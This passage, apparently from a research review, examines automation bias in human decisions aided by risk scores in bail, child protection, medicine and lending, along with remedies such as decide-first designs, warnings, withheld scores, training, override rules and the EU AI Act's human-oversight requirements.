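In the example, this is −15 − 5*ℓ*, which is an improvement for any value of *ℓ*. If commission errors had risen by five instead, the recommendation would have been worthwhile only if *ℓ* was less than 3. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, a commentary on the method, D’Amour (2025) points out that researchers can get the same result from two familiar figures: the share of people released and the share of all people who were released and then failed.

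The method also works at a child-protection hotline, with the roles of the two errors reversed. If investigators reliably recognise danger, an agency can count needless investigations directly and calculate the change in the number of endangered children it misses from the change in the number it finds.

This reasoning assumes that the score affects outcomes only through the judge's decision. A defendant who learned that a computer had rated him dangerous might behave differently as a result. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the trial's final results, explains that prosecutors and defence lawyers also saw the assessment. A lawyer could have told a client about it, although nothing suggests that this happened often. The method also assumes that a recommendation in one case does not affect decisions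 in another. To make this more plausible, Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests, which left 1,891 cases.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations did not significantly change the judge's omission errors, commission errors or total errors. The judge gave signature bonds in almost the same share of cases with the recommendations (74.4%) as without them (74.8%), so the two errors could hardly have moved in opposite directions. The researchers also found no clear sign that the judge chose the right recommendations to override.

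The recommendations changed some decisions, but the improvements may have offset the mistakes, leaving an average effect of zero. The data were interim, covering about 40% of the cases in the trial, and came from one judge in one county. Ben-Michael and colleagues present the results as an illustration of their method.

### What the trial can only bound

Comparing the judge with the PSA alone is harder because no group of defendants had their bail set by the PSA. The outcome of release can be observed when the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge released the defendant, but not when the PSA recommended release and the judge imposed cash bail. The second case made up 9.4% of hearings in which the judge did not receive the PSA's recommendation.

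Following the PSA would have added 9.4 errors per 100 hearings if all of those defendants would have committed crimes, and removed 9.4 if none of them would have. On these hearings alone, the difference in total errors could therefore lie anywhere in a range almost 19 percentage points wide. D'Amour explains how combining both groups can narrow the range, because the judge may have released more of the relevant defendants in one group than in the other. Narrowing it further requires extra assumptions about how the judge decides.

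Bounds can still answer some questions. If a defendant got a signature bond when the PSA recommended cash bail, and committed no crime, the PSA alone would have made a commission error that the judge avoided. If such cases make up more than 9.4% of hearings, the PSA alone must produce more needless cash bail than the judge, whatever the hidden outcomes are. Ben-Michael and colleagues found substantially more commission errors under the PSA alone, and no clear difference in omission errors. The unaided judge was clearly better if a needless cash bail counted at least 1.78 times as much as a missed crime. At the lower values they tested, the data did not show which was better.

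When a court cannot run an experiment, researchers may be able to use differences in leniency between judges, as Angelova, Dobbie and Yang did. Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released. The algorithm selects some of them to detain until its release rate matches that of a stricter judge. Researchers then compare failures among the remaining defendants with failures among those the stricter judge released. This works only if the judges handle similar cases, and it cannot test an algorithm more lenient than the most lenient judge.

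Another difficulty is that a risk score can change decisions without a clear change in outcomes. In the final results from Dane County, Danser and colleagues report that access to the PSA moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. For example, defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime received signature bonds in 45% of cases with the PSA and 58% without it. Yet across all defendants, 28% committed a new crime in the group with the PSA and 27% in the group without it, and missed court dates and days in jail did not change significantly.

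Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may have been poor at separating high-risk from low-risk defendants in this county, and bail may have done little to prevent misconduct. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave after one bail decision but not after another. This affects what a correct decision means in the trial, because cash bail counts as correct if the defendant would have committed a crime after a signature bond, even if he pays the bail and commits the same crime anyway.

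## Changing what the decision-maker sees

An agency that finds its staff following wrong scores can delay the score, add information to it or leave it out. Most experiments on such changes measure over-reliance without separating wrong suggestions to act from wrong suggestions to do nothing. A change that reduces over-reliance on average may therefore reduce only one of the two errors, or make the other worse.

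### Judging the case before seeing the score

If a hotline worker has to record a decision before the score appears, a low score can't discourage her from reading the file. In an earlier example, a worker missed 28% of dangerous reports without a score and 70% with a wrongly low one. If she decides first, then abandons one in ten of her correct decisions after seeing the low score, she misses 0.28 + 0.72 × 0.1, or about 35%. She is unlikely to do better than 28%, because a low score will seem to confirm her earlier mistakes.

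Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), tested several ways of presenting a risk score and structuring the decision. People recruited online predicted how defendants would behave before trial and whether loan applicants would repay. Their predictions were more accurate with a score than without one under almost every arrangement. But no arrangement led people to adjust their reliance on the score to how well it performed, and they could not judge its accuracy or their own.

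Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, cite earlier research in which people decided better when they saw a recommendation after making their own decision. They tested this order and two other designs with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some participants chose first and could revise their choice after seeing a simulated AI system's suggestion. Others either waited 30 seconds for the suggestion or had to click a button to see it. They call all three designs "cognitive forcing functions" because the designs interrupt quick decisions and push people to think.

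Taken together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation at once. Participants still followed some wrong suggestions where they would have done better alone. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. The combined result doesn't show how well deciding first works by itself. The study also didn't measure commission or omission errors, because choosing the wrong ingredient is neither a needless intervention nor a missed danger.

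Later studies suggest that making a first judgement gives only partial protection. The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* had recorded their own estimates two weeks earlier, yet still gave the AI system's figure almost half the weight. By contrast, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a laboratory study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Changing predictions so rarely limits both the harm from wrong scores and the benefit from correct ones.

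Forming a view before seeing the score may protect better against omission errors than against commission errors. In Douglas County, where teams did this, only two decisions changed after the score was opened. Both followed high scores and moved towards action. Two decisions are too few to establish a pattern, but they fit the preference for action that Skitka found. A worker who has decided to close a report may reconsider when she sees a score of 19, whether or not that score is accurate.

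### Showing uncertainty

A single number can make a risk estimate look more precise than it is. If the screen showed a range, such as "6, but possibly 2 to 17", a worker would have a reason to keep reading despite the low score. A high score shown with a range of 8 to 20 would also give her a reason to check the file before acting. But a worker who would rather investigate than risk missing a child may look only at the upper end of each range, and so make fewer omission errors but more commission errors.

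A field experiment in college admissions shows how much uncertainty a single score can hide. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two models that predicted admission to a selective American university from the same information about applicants. They built one model from a single year of past applications and the other from two. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave different scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random.

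Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues conclude that which score officers saw had little effect on their decisions. However, only about 4% of these applicants were admitted when officers saw the lower score, and the 95% interval extends to an increase of about 1.1 points, so the higher score could have raised admissions by as much as a quarter.

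The officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have relied on it but ignored small differences. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also does not show whether displaying uncertainty helps, because the officers saw one number and no sign that another model disagreed. The results cannot be divided into commission and omission errors, because no admission decision is objectively correct.

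One of Buçinca and colleagues' comparison designs showed the simulated system's confidence as a percentage beside its suggestion when that confidence was low. As a group, the two designs without forcing, including this one, left people more reliant on wrong suggestions than the three forcing designs. People may also overlook extra figures, as the Douglas County teams did when they discussed the score out of 20 but not the percentages beside it.

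Displaying uncertainty can also fail when a score is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low. For example, a model given one of Allegheny's false zeros could have produced a narrow range around a score that was far too low.

### Explanations and displayed inputs

An explanation should help people recognise a score that rests on bad reasoning or bad data, but how well it does this depends partly on which inputs it includes. If the screen lists the three entries that raised a score most, a worker can spot a wrongly high score by checking whether one of them is out of date. A wrongly low score often results from missing information, which won't appear in that list. Workers could catch that mistake only if the screen also showed the zeros, such as "previous reports: 0" for a mother with four previous reports.

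Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, cite studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance and others in which they increased it. They also cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that explanations did not significantly affect how well people and AI systems performed together. One reason may be that people treat an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, without examining its content.

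In the meal experiment, the explanation listed the ingredients the system had recognised. Participants could compare this list with the photograph, much as a hotline worker could compare displayed inputs with the file. The forcing designs used the same explanation but made people decide first, wait or ask for it, which reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions. Displaying the inputs therefore seems to help more when something makes people stop and read them.

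Another approach is to give people only part of the explanation, so that they have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that partial explanations reduced over-reliance in two experiments, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and one in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Microsoft (2024), in a review of about 50 papers on generative AI, also finds that explanations designed to help people verify an answer reduced over-reliance. Both results concern answers that people can check immediately. A worker can immediately check the inputs to a risk score, but not whether the predicted harm will happen.

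None of these results separates commission errors from omission errors. If seeing a list of the score's inputs discourages a worker from opening the file, she can still find an incorrect input that raised the score, but she will miss a danger recorded only in the file.

### Warnings about error

A warning is easy to add and could make people check more carefully. Vicente and Matute tested this in three experiments. Participants classified images of invented tissue samples as positive or negative for an invented disease, according to which of two colours covered more of the sample. For each of the first 60 samples, they saw an AI system's recommendation, which was wrong for ten of them. They then classified 25 more without help.

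In the first experiment, 175 university students read different descriptions of the system. Some read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, others that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. When the recommendation was wrong, the first group misclassified 13% of the samples, the second 20%, and the third 29%.

Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising the risk of error works better than emphasising accuracy. The averages favour emphasising error, but the difference between the two descriptions was not statistically significant. The only groups that differed significantly were the students who read about the 20% error rate and those who read nothing, and they did so only in the second half of the assisted samples. In an earlier study that Vicente and Matute cite, Kim and Song found no difference between the two ways of stating the same accuracy.

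Awareness that some recommendations were wrong did not by itself keep people from making mistakes. Students who had read nothing about accuracy misclassified the most samples, although they later estimated that 22% of the recommendations were wrong, which was closer to the true 17% than either informed group's estimate.

The second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, tested a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. For half of the participants, the wrong recommendations were false positives, which could lead to commission errors. For the other half, they were false negatives, which could lead to omission errors.

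| Wrong recommendation | Misclassified without a warning | Misclassified with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| False positive (commission) | 35% | 15% |
| False negative (omission) | 24% | 19% |

The warning appeared to prevent more commission errors than omission errors, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). In the third experiment, the same warning hardly helped while the AI system was on. Warned participants misclassified 32% of the samples with wrong recommendations, counting both kinds of error, and unwarned participants misclassified 35%, compared with 4% for people who worked without the system. The warning's effect on either kind of error is therefore uncertain.

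In the third experiment, the warning did seem to help later. After the system was switched off, participants still tended to repeat its mistakes, but those who had been warned did so less often (15% against 24%). Similarly, workers who use a faulty score for months might carry its errors into cases without a score, and a warning could limit that.

These experiments could not detect the main drawback of a warning, that people may reject correct advice. The samples were so easy that participants classified most of them correctly whatever the system recommended. A hotline worker who distrusts all scores could ignore a correct score of 19 and miss a child it would have helped her find.

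The wording of a warning may also affect the two kinds of error differently. If a screen presented the Colorado tool's predictions as error rates, the highest scores would look wrong about half the time and the lowest almost never. A worker might then distrust high scores and trust low ones even more, which would reduce commission errors but add omission errors. A warning on low scores could instead list what the model leaves out, such as the current allegation or records from another state.

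### Withholding uncertain scores

If a model can estimate which of its scores are likely to be wrong, the system could hide those scores and leave the decisions to the person. Researchers call this selective prediction. They often evaluate it by simulation, combining the model's results on some cases with people's unaided results on the rest. Such simulations assume that people who see that a score has been withheld decide as they would without the system.

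*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* tests that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine American states. They read about real patients admitted to hospital with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortage of oxygen that can have several causes at once. For each patient, the clinicians decided whether to treat pneumonia with antibiotics, heart failure with diuretics and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease with steroids. A model gave each condition a score from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 or more meant the condition was likely.

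Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the model's scores and 134 to use a screen that hid the wrong ones and displayed the message "the model defers to you". Each clinician treated three patients without the model and then six with it. The researchers could hide every wrong score because they already knew the diagnoses. They also hid some correct scores, about 11% of all those hidden, because a real system would sometimes do so too.

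The results below cover only decisions in which the score was wrong or withheld. Wrong scores were too low for patients who had the condition, which could cause omission errors, and too high for patients who did not, which could cause commission errors.

| | No model | Wrong scores shown | Wrong scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needless treatment (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
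| Missed treatment (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the wrongly high scores removed almost all the extra needless treatment. But when the wrongly low scores were hidden, clinicians missed about as many treatments as when they saw them. Both rates of missed treatment, 41% and 42%, were significantly higher than when clinicians worked without the model. The simulations' assumption therefore held fairly well for commission errors but not for omission errors.

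The unaided patients always came first, so comparisons with the first column are less secure than the comparison between the other two columns, where both groups worked in the same order. But Jabbour and colleagues tested each group only against the unaided decisions, so they did not directly test the apparent 14-point benefit for needless treatment.

The wrong scores did harm even though clinicians had read the whole case before seeing any score. Reading the case first does not seem to be enough, but recording a decision before seeing the score might have protected them better.

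A real system would probably perform worse than this one because it could not identify which scores were wrong. Suppose that a tool withholds 200 uncertain scores for children in danger, 80 of them wrongly low and 120 correctly high. Assume that workers miss 41% of the children when the score shown is wrongly low, 15% when it is correctly high and 42% when it is withheld. They would miss about 51 children if the tool showed every score and 84 if it withheld them. The 15% is invented and the other rates come from clinicians, but the problem is general. If withholding wrongly low scores prevents no omission errors, the agency loses the correct warnings without any benefit.

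Withholding uncertain scores also can't protect people from faults that don't raise the model's measured uncertainty, such as Allegheny's false zeros. An agency might do better to withhold scores when a separate check finds missing or contradictory data, and to tell the worker which records to look up.

### Why a missing score might reassure

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a withheld score to mean that the model had found no disease. Their study did not test this interpretation. All clinicians in that group had to confirm that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" before they could continue. But people can accept such a statement and still treat a missing score as a mild "no" when deciding quickly.

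The visible scores may also have drawn attention to the other conditions. If the screen showed a high score for heart failure but hid the score for pneumonia, a clinician might think of heart failure first, treat it and stop looking for other conditions.

Clinicians gave about as much needless treatment when scores were withheld as they did without the model (41% against 40%), although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small fall. Needless treatment should have fallen if clinicians had treated a withheld score as a "no" or had simply forgotten the condition. They also rated the cases with withheld scores as slightly harder, so they may have become worse at recognising disease as well as less inclined to treat it.

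Experience with similar tools may affect how clinicians respond when a model withholds its score. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in their practice, missed treatments were 13 percentage points more common when the score was withheld than when they worked without the model. Among the 78 who had used one, the difference was 2 points. The researchers did not test whether the difference between the two groups could be due to chance, and the experienced group also included more physicians and more older clinicians.

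A different experiment, by Bondi and colleagues in wildlife conservation, found that withholding scores reduced the harm from wrong ones. Jabbour and colleagues point out that its participants saw either all of the system's output or none of it, so they had no other scores to go by when one was withheld. If a hotline screen shows one score for the whole report, withholding it likewise leaves the worker with no other scores. If the screen lists every child and withholds only one score, a worker who sees a 3 and a 4 for the siblings may assume that the third child is safe too.

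To test whether people take a blank or a deferral as reassurance, researchers could give several groups the same cases and vary only the message. One group might see a blank, another "the model defers to you", and a third "not enough data to rule out high risk". If the third group missed fewer dangerous cases than the other two, those groups had probably taken what they saw as reassurance.

### Showing only high scores

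An agency could also hide all scores below a threshold, however certain the model is. Workers would then never see a green 3 or a recommendation to close a report, so nobody could cite a low score as grounds for doing nothing. But workers would soon learn that a blank screen means a score below the threshold, and it could reassure them just as a low score would.

In experiments with alarms by Skitka and by Lyell and colleagues, students missed more problems when an aid gave no alert than when they had no aid. Neither experiment compared the absence of an alert with a displayed low score, so it is unclear which misleads people more.

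Hiding low scores also removes useful information. Most of the Allegheny reports that lost their mandatory label still displayed fairly high scores. If the screen had shown only scores of 18 or more, staff would have seen no score for many of those reports. Correct low scores also seem to help staff avoid needless investigations, and hiding them would remove that benefit. Wrongly high scores would still appear, so the change would not directly protect against commission errors.

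A possible compromise is to let the worker decide first and show her the score only if she wants to close a high-scoring report. Because she would already have decided, the absence of a score could not shorten her first reading of that file. Over time, however, she might read less carefully because she expected the system to stop her from closing a dangerous case. An agency could test for this by planting cases with wrongly low scores.

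The table gives the evidence on each change. "Not separated" means that a study measured reliance on wrong advice without distinguishing commission errors from omission errors.

| Change | Commission errors | Omission errors |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the case first | Not separated; fewer wrong suggestions followed when Buçinca and colleagues combined three forcing designs | Not separated; same result |
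| Showing uncertainty | No separate evidence; Lee and colleagues did not display uncertainty | No separate evidence |
| Explanations and displayed inputs | Not separated; mixed results | Not separated; mixed results |
| Warnings about error | Fell from 35% to 15% in one experiment by Vicente and Matute; no clear effect on the two errors combined in the next | Fell from 24% to 19%, which could be chance; no clear effect on the two errors combined in the next |
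| Withholding wrong scores | 41%, against 55% with wrong scores shown and 40% without the model | 42%, against 41% with wrong scores shown and 31% without the model |
| Showing only high scores | No direct evidence | No direct evidence; silent aids increased missed problems in two experiments |

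## Training, override rules and accountability

An agency can also leave the display as it is and change how it trains its staff, who must approve their decisions and what it holds them responsible for. Like changes to the display, these measures often affect one type of error more than the other.

### Teaching people about the two errors

Skitka tested three remedies in one experiment, using the same flight simulation and imperfect aid as before. The 144 students worked in 48 two-person crews and 48 one-person crews, and each crew completed four flights. The aid gave six wrong instructions and failed to announce six events over those flights.

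Each crew received one of three kinds of training. In ordinary training, students were told that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map. In a stricter version, they were told that they had to check them, and in the fullest version they were also taught about commission and omission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

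| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Students could check | 3.84 (64%) |
| Students must check | 3.31 (55%) |
| Students must check, and learned about both errors | 2.59 (43%) |

Omission errors averaged 1.85 out of six, and none of the three remedies significantly reduced them. Neither the "Verify" prompt nor a second person significantly reduced commission errors.

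The fullest training cut commission errors by about a third compared with ordinary training, but students who received it still followed more than two in five wrong instructions. Skitka's test statistic implies a very strong effect, but the averages and standard deviations in the same report imply a weaker one, with a p-value of about 0.03. By the same calculation, the gap between 2.59 and 3.31 could be due to chance, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from learning about the errors and how much from the order to check.

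The result for omission errors is also uncertain, because with only 32 crews for each kind of training, the experiment would probably have missed a reduction of half an error per crew, which is more than a quarter of the average. Still, training would plausibly help less with omission errors, because nothing prompts a trained student to check when the aid is silent. The "Verify" prompt couldn't help either, because it appeared only with instructions. Training might work better at a hotline, where a displayed low score can prompt a check. Trainers could teach workers to look for earlier injuries and new household members whenever they see a low score.

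The failure of the pairs is more surprising, because if two students each independently missed 30% of the silent events, only 9% of the events would be missed by both. The experiment was large enough to detect a drop of that size, so the partners probably did not watch independently. Only the pilot could press the buttons, and the co-pilot had to work on 75 multiplication problems as well as watch the screen. Each may also have relied on the other. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people looking for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

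### Practice with an aid that fails

Skitka's students heard about the errors from an instructor, but an agency could also let its staff work with wrong scores during training. Lyell and Coiera found that people make more errors with constantly accurate automation, which is indirect evidence that such training could help. Dell'Acqua's formal model of people working with AI, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, suggests a reason for those errors. As the AI gets better, people gain less from effort and attention, so a better AI can lead to worse joint decisions.

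Long experience with a reliable system may not have the same benefit as practice with a failing one. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a study in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. If everyday work with mostly correct scores makes people less watchful, an agency would have to repeat practice with a failing system from time to time.

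The choice of practice cases could also make one type of error more likely. Trainers may be tempted to use notorious cases in which a child died after a low score. Staff would then learn to distrust low scores but not high ones, and might investigate more families unnecessarily. A balanced set would also include families whose high scores came from outdated or mistaken entries, and many correct scores so that staff do not learn to reject every score.

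### Answering for the decision

Skitka found a link between offloading responsibility and making errors, which suggests that people might check more carefully if they had to answer for their decisions. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested this idea in two groups of participants and reported that accountability helped.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 students identified friends and enemies in simulated combat, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared when the researchers held students accountable. The result does not separate commission errors, such as firing on one's own side, from omission errors, such as missing an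 enemy.

In a field experiment, Lu and colleagues told some evaluators of small-loan applications that they, not the AI system, were the primary decision-makers. According to *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Lu's summary of his research, these evaluators felt more responsible, processed information more deeply and were more discerning about the AI's advice, without making worse decisions. The study is still under review, and feeling responsible for a decision is different from having to answer to someone for it.

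Accountability can also distort decisions. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla point out in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people who anticipate what someone else wants may decide less well. If a hotline's managers ask questions only after a child has died, a worker can protect herself by investigating every doubtful report, but she will then make more commission errors as well as fewer omission errors. If she can excuse closing a report by pointing to its low score, as Albright's explanation of judges' behaviour suggests, accountability could make her follow wrongly low scores more often.

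Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied loan officers at a company that lends to small businesses. The officers added more to profits, beyond what the AI's recommendations achieved, when they collected and used "soft" information about applicants, and less when they were mentally tired, were averse to algorithms or had interests that conflicted with the lender's. Their soft information was more valuable when the company judged them on both the quantity and the quality of the loans they approved.

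A likely reason is that each measure limits a different mistake. If the company judges officers only on quality, they can reject every doubtful applicant, and if it judges them only on quantity, they can approve nearly everyone. A hotline could similarly judge its workers both by what their investigations find and by a random review of the low-scoring reports they close.

Holding a worker accountable is also unfair if she had no time to check. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish "weak" automation bias, in which a person doesn't consult accessible evidence that contradicts the decision aid, from "strong" automation bias, in which she knows of the evidence and follows the aid anyway. They associate the weak form with negligence and the strong form with undue deference. They do not count errors caused by an unreasonable workload as automation bias. An agency that gives a worker ten minutes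 to read a 300-page file should reduce her workload before it disciplines her for missing something.

### Who has to approve an override

Allegheny's original rule, which required a supervisor's approval only for closing a labelled report, can lower the risk at which a worker investigates. Suppose, as before, that the burden of an investigation is a tenth of the harm it can avert, so that the break-even risk is 10%. If asking permission to close the report is half as burdensome for the worker as an investigation, and she gives that burden the same weight as any other, she will investigate above a 5% risk. If she instead needed permission to investigate, she would do so only above a 15% risk.

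The rule is useful because a supervisor can stop a worker from wrongly closing a report with a correctly high score. But the supervisor's review depends on the score being right. The software fault that removed mandatory labels also removed that review. A wrongly low score can therefore both mislead the worker and keep her supervisor from reviewing the decision.

Requiring approval for any departure from the score would make errors harder to correct whether the score is too high or too low, even though the rule looks even-handed. A truly even-handed rule would send both investigations and closures to a second person, whether or not they followed the score. That person should decide before seeing the score or the first worker's choice, to avoid the problem of Skitka's pairs.

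Such a rule takes a lot of staff time. In the example of 1,000 reports, workers closed 92 of the 260 flagged reports, 72 with wrongly high scores and 20 with correctly high ones. Under the one-sided rule, a supervisor would need about 15 hours to review those 92 closures at ten minutes each. Reading all 1,000 reports a second time would take 167 hours.

A second reader would spend most of the extra time on reports with low scores. Suppose workers investigated 10% of the 720 harmless reports with low scores. They would then close 662 unflagged reports, including 14 about children in danger. Rereading all 662 would take about 110 hours. If the second reader recognised half of the 14 dangerous cases, she would prevent seven omission errors, at almost 16 hours each. Rereading the 168 flagged reports that workers sent for investigation would take 28 hours. If she recognised half of the 108 needless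 investigations among them, she would prevent 54, at about half an hour each.

Checking flagged reports before an investigation would probably save time overall, because an investigation takes far longer than half an hour. Checking low-scoring closures takes much longer per error found, but spending 16 hours may still be worthwhile to protect a child from serious harm.

Another option is to show the score only to the supervisor. Lu's summary describes an unpublished experiment on purchasing at a Chinese environmental technology firm. Buyers put in more effort when only managers saw the AI's recommendations. When the buyers saw the recommendations, they relied on them too much, put in less effort and had higher costs. At a hotline, hiding the score from the worker would keep a low score from discouraging a careful first reading, but the score could still mislead the supervisor unless she also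 read the file.

### Structured disagreement and discussion

The loan experiment in *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2026) examined when people should reject an algorithm's recommendation. Evaluators first decided on a loan application without the algorithm's recommendation, then saw it and made a final decision. The researchers varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant, and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons.

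The final decisions were better than those of either the evaluators or the algorithm alone. Seeing the algorithm's reasons reduced the benefit of collaboration when evaluators had limited information, but increased it when they had rich information. Evaluators who know little about an applicant may be unable to check those reasons. A hotline worker with the caller's account and a full file is more like the evaluators who had rich information.

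In lending, rejecting a borrower who would have repaid corresponds to a commission error, and lending to one who defaults corresponds to an omission error. Lu said in an ASU News interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, that the collaboration reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing risky approvals.

The improvement came from a small number of well-chosen corrections, because the algorithm was already highly accurate. Evaluators disagreed more often, and at the right times, when the algorithm's recommendation seemed to conflict with the facts it emphasised, for example when it recommended rejection but emphasised favourable facts. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. ASU News attributes the result to encouraging loan officers to question the AI, but the experiment varied the information they saw, not how much they were encouraged. A rule requiring staff to disagree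 more often could have a different effect.

Colleagues can also disagree with a worker's decision. In the Colorado trial, the tool reduced disparities more in larger teams, and Grimon and Mills think group discussion may have been crucial to the tool's success. Because the county did not assign workers to teams at random, other differences between the teams could explain the pattern.

The Colorado teams worked differently from Skitka's pairs. Everyone on a team considered the same report, with one person typically looking up records while another took notes, and the team had to agree on what to do. But discussion doesn't guarantee that a team will catch a wrongly low score. The Douglas County teams never questioned a score that agreed with their own view. A team could ask one member to argue for investigating before it closes a report, although this would lengthen a process that already uses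 an hour of staff time when five people spend 12 minutes on a report.

### Moving the threshold

Changing the threshold requires no training or extra reviewers, but it reduces one type of error while increasing the other. In the example, the model flags 80 of the 100 high-risk reports and 180 of the other 900. Suppose the agency raises the threshold so that the model flags 60 of the high-risk reports and 90 of the others. Workers still follow 60% of wrongly high scores and 70% of wrongly low ones.

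| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly high scores | 180 | 90 |
| Wrongly low scores | 20 | 40 |
| Commission errors | 108 | 54 |
| Omission errors | 14 | 28 |

The higher threshold prevents 54 commission errors and adds 14 omission errors. If an omission error is *k* times as harmful as a commission error, the total harm is 108 + 14*k* with the lower threshold and 54 + 28*k* with the higher one. These totals are equal when *k* is 54/14, or about 3.9, and the lower threshold is better only if *k* is higher than that.

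Overrides of correct scores raise the break-even value of *k*. If workers still close a quarter of the correctly flagged reports and investigate 10% of the harmless unflagged ones, the hotline misses 34 high-risk reports and conducts 180 needless investigations with the lower threshold, compared with 43 and 135 with the higher one. The higher threshold therefore avoids 45 needless investigations but misses nine more high-risk reports, which raises the break-even value to 5.

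The follow rates may also change, because the 20 high-risk reports that lose their flag have scores just below the new threshold, and workers may question such scores more readily than very low ones. If workers close only half of these 20 reports, there are 24 omission errors instead of 28, and the break-even value rises from 3.9 to 5.4.

Training can also change the best threshold. If it reduces commission errors by a third, as in Skitka's experiment, and leaves omission errors unchanged, the lower threshold produces 72 commission errors and the higher one 36. The break-even value then falls from 3.9 to about 2.6. An agency whose staff get better at rejecting false alarms can therefore justify flagging more reports.

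The calculation does not determine what *k* should be. But an agency that chooses a threshold has accepted some trade-off between needless investigations and missed children, even if nobody has written it down.

### The legal duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in policing, education, employment and credit. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

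These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III. Under the amended Article 113, the date is 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems that fall under EU product safety law, such as some medical devices. The 2027 date would probably apply to police tools such as VioGén if they meet the Act's definition of an AI system.

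The amendment also weakened a separate duty to train staff. Providers and the organisations that use AI, which the Act calls deployers, previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they now have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. Legislators considered the stricter duty unsuitable for some organisations and a particular burden on small ones.

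Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Separate confirmation is a stronger safeguard than the shared monitoring that failed in Skitka's pairs. But it protects only against acting on a false match, because nobody has to check the result when the system fails to recognise someone.

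Article 14 of the AI Act requires only providers to enable awareness of automation bias, although the Act also requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the awareness duty falls on the wrong organisation, or at least on too few. The provider controls the design and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, staffing and much of the training.

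Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that providers may treat the duty as only requiring them to tell users that the bias exists. Skitka's experiment suggests that even proper instruction, with an order to check, may reduce commission errors but have no detectable effect on omission errors. A short notice would probably achieve less. Because the Act does not mention algorithm aversion, providers could also go too far and encourage people to reject correct output. At a hotline, that could mean more wrongful overrides in both directions.

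Enforcement will be difficult because a regulator would have to show that automation bias occurred. For many decisions nobody knows what the correct outcome would have been, and a single mistake doesn't prove a bias. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore propose that the technical standards supporting the EU AI Act refer to current research on how people use AI, and that both providers and deployers be accountable.

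Other critics doubt that a person in the process is much of a safeguard. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, researcher Johannes Walter says that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea". Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* describes Ruschemeier and Hondrich's argument that automation bias can distort decisions formally under human control. A person may then be officially responsible for a decision that the machine's output largely determined.

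These criticisms apply most clearly where staff accept nearly every rating, and less to the Colorado teams, who used information that the tool lacked. A law can require that people be able to override a score, but it is much harder to require that they have the time and information to do so well.

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a proposal by Green to shift the burden from individuals to institutions. An agency would have to justify using an AI system and evaluate it, and the public would have a say through democratic review. For a risk score, the evaluation could include planted cases with scores that are too high or too low. The agency would then have to show how often its staff catch each kind of error before relying on them as a safeguard.
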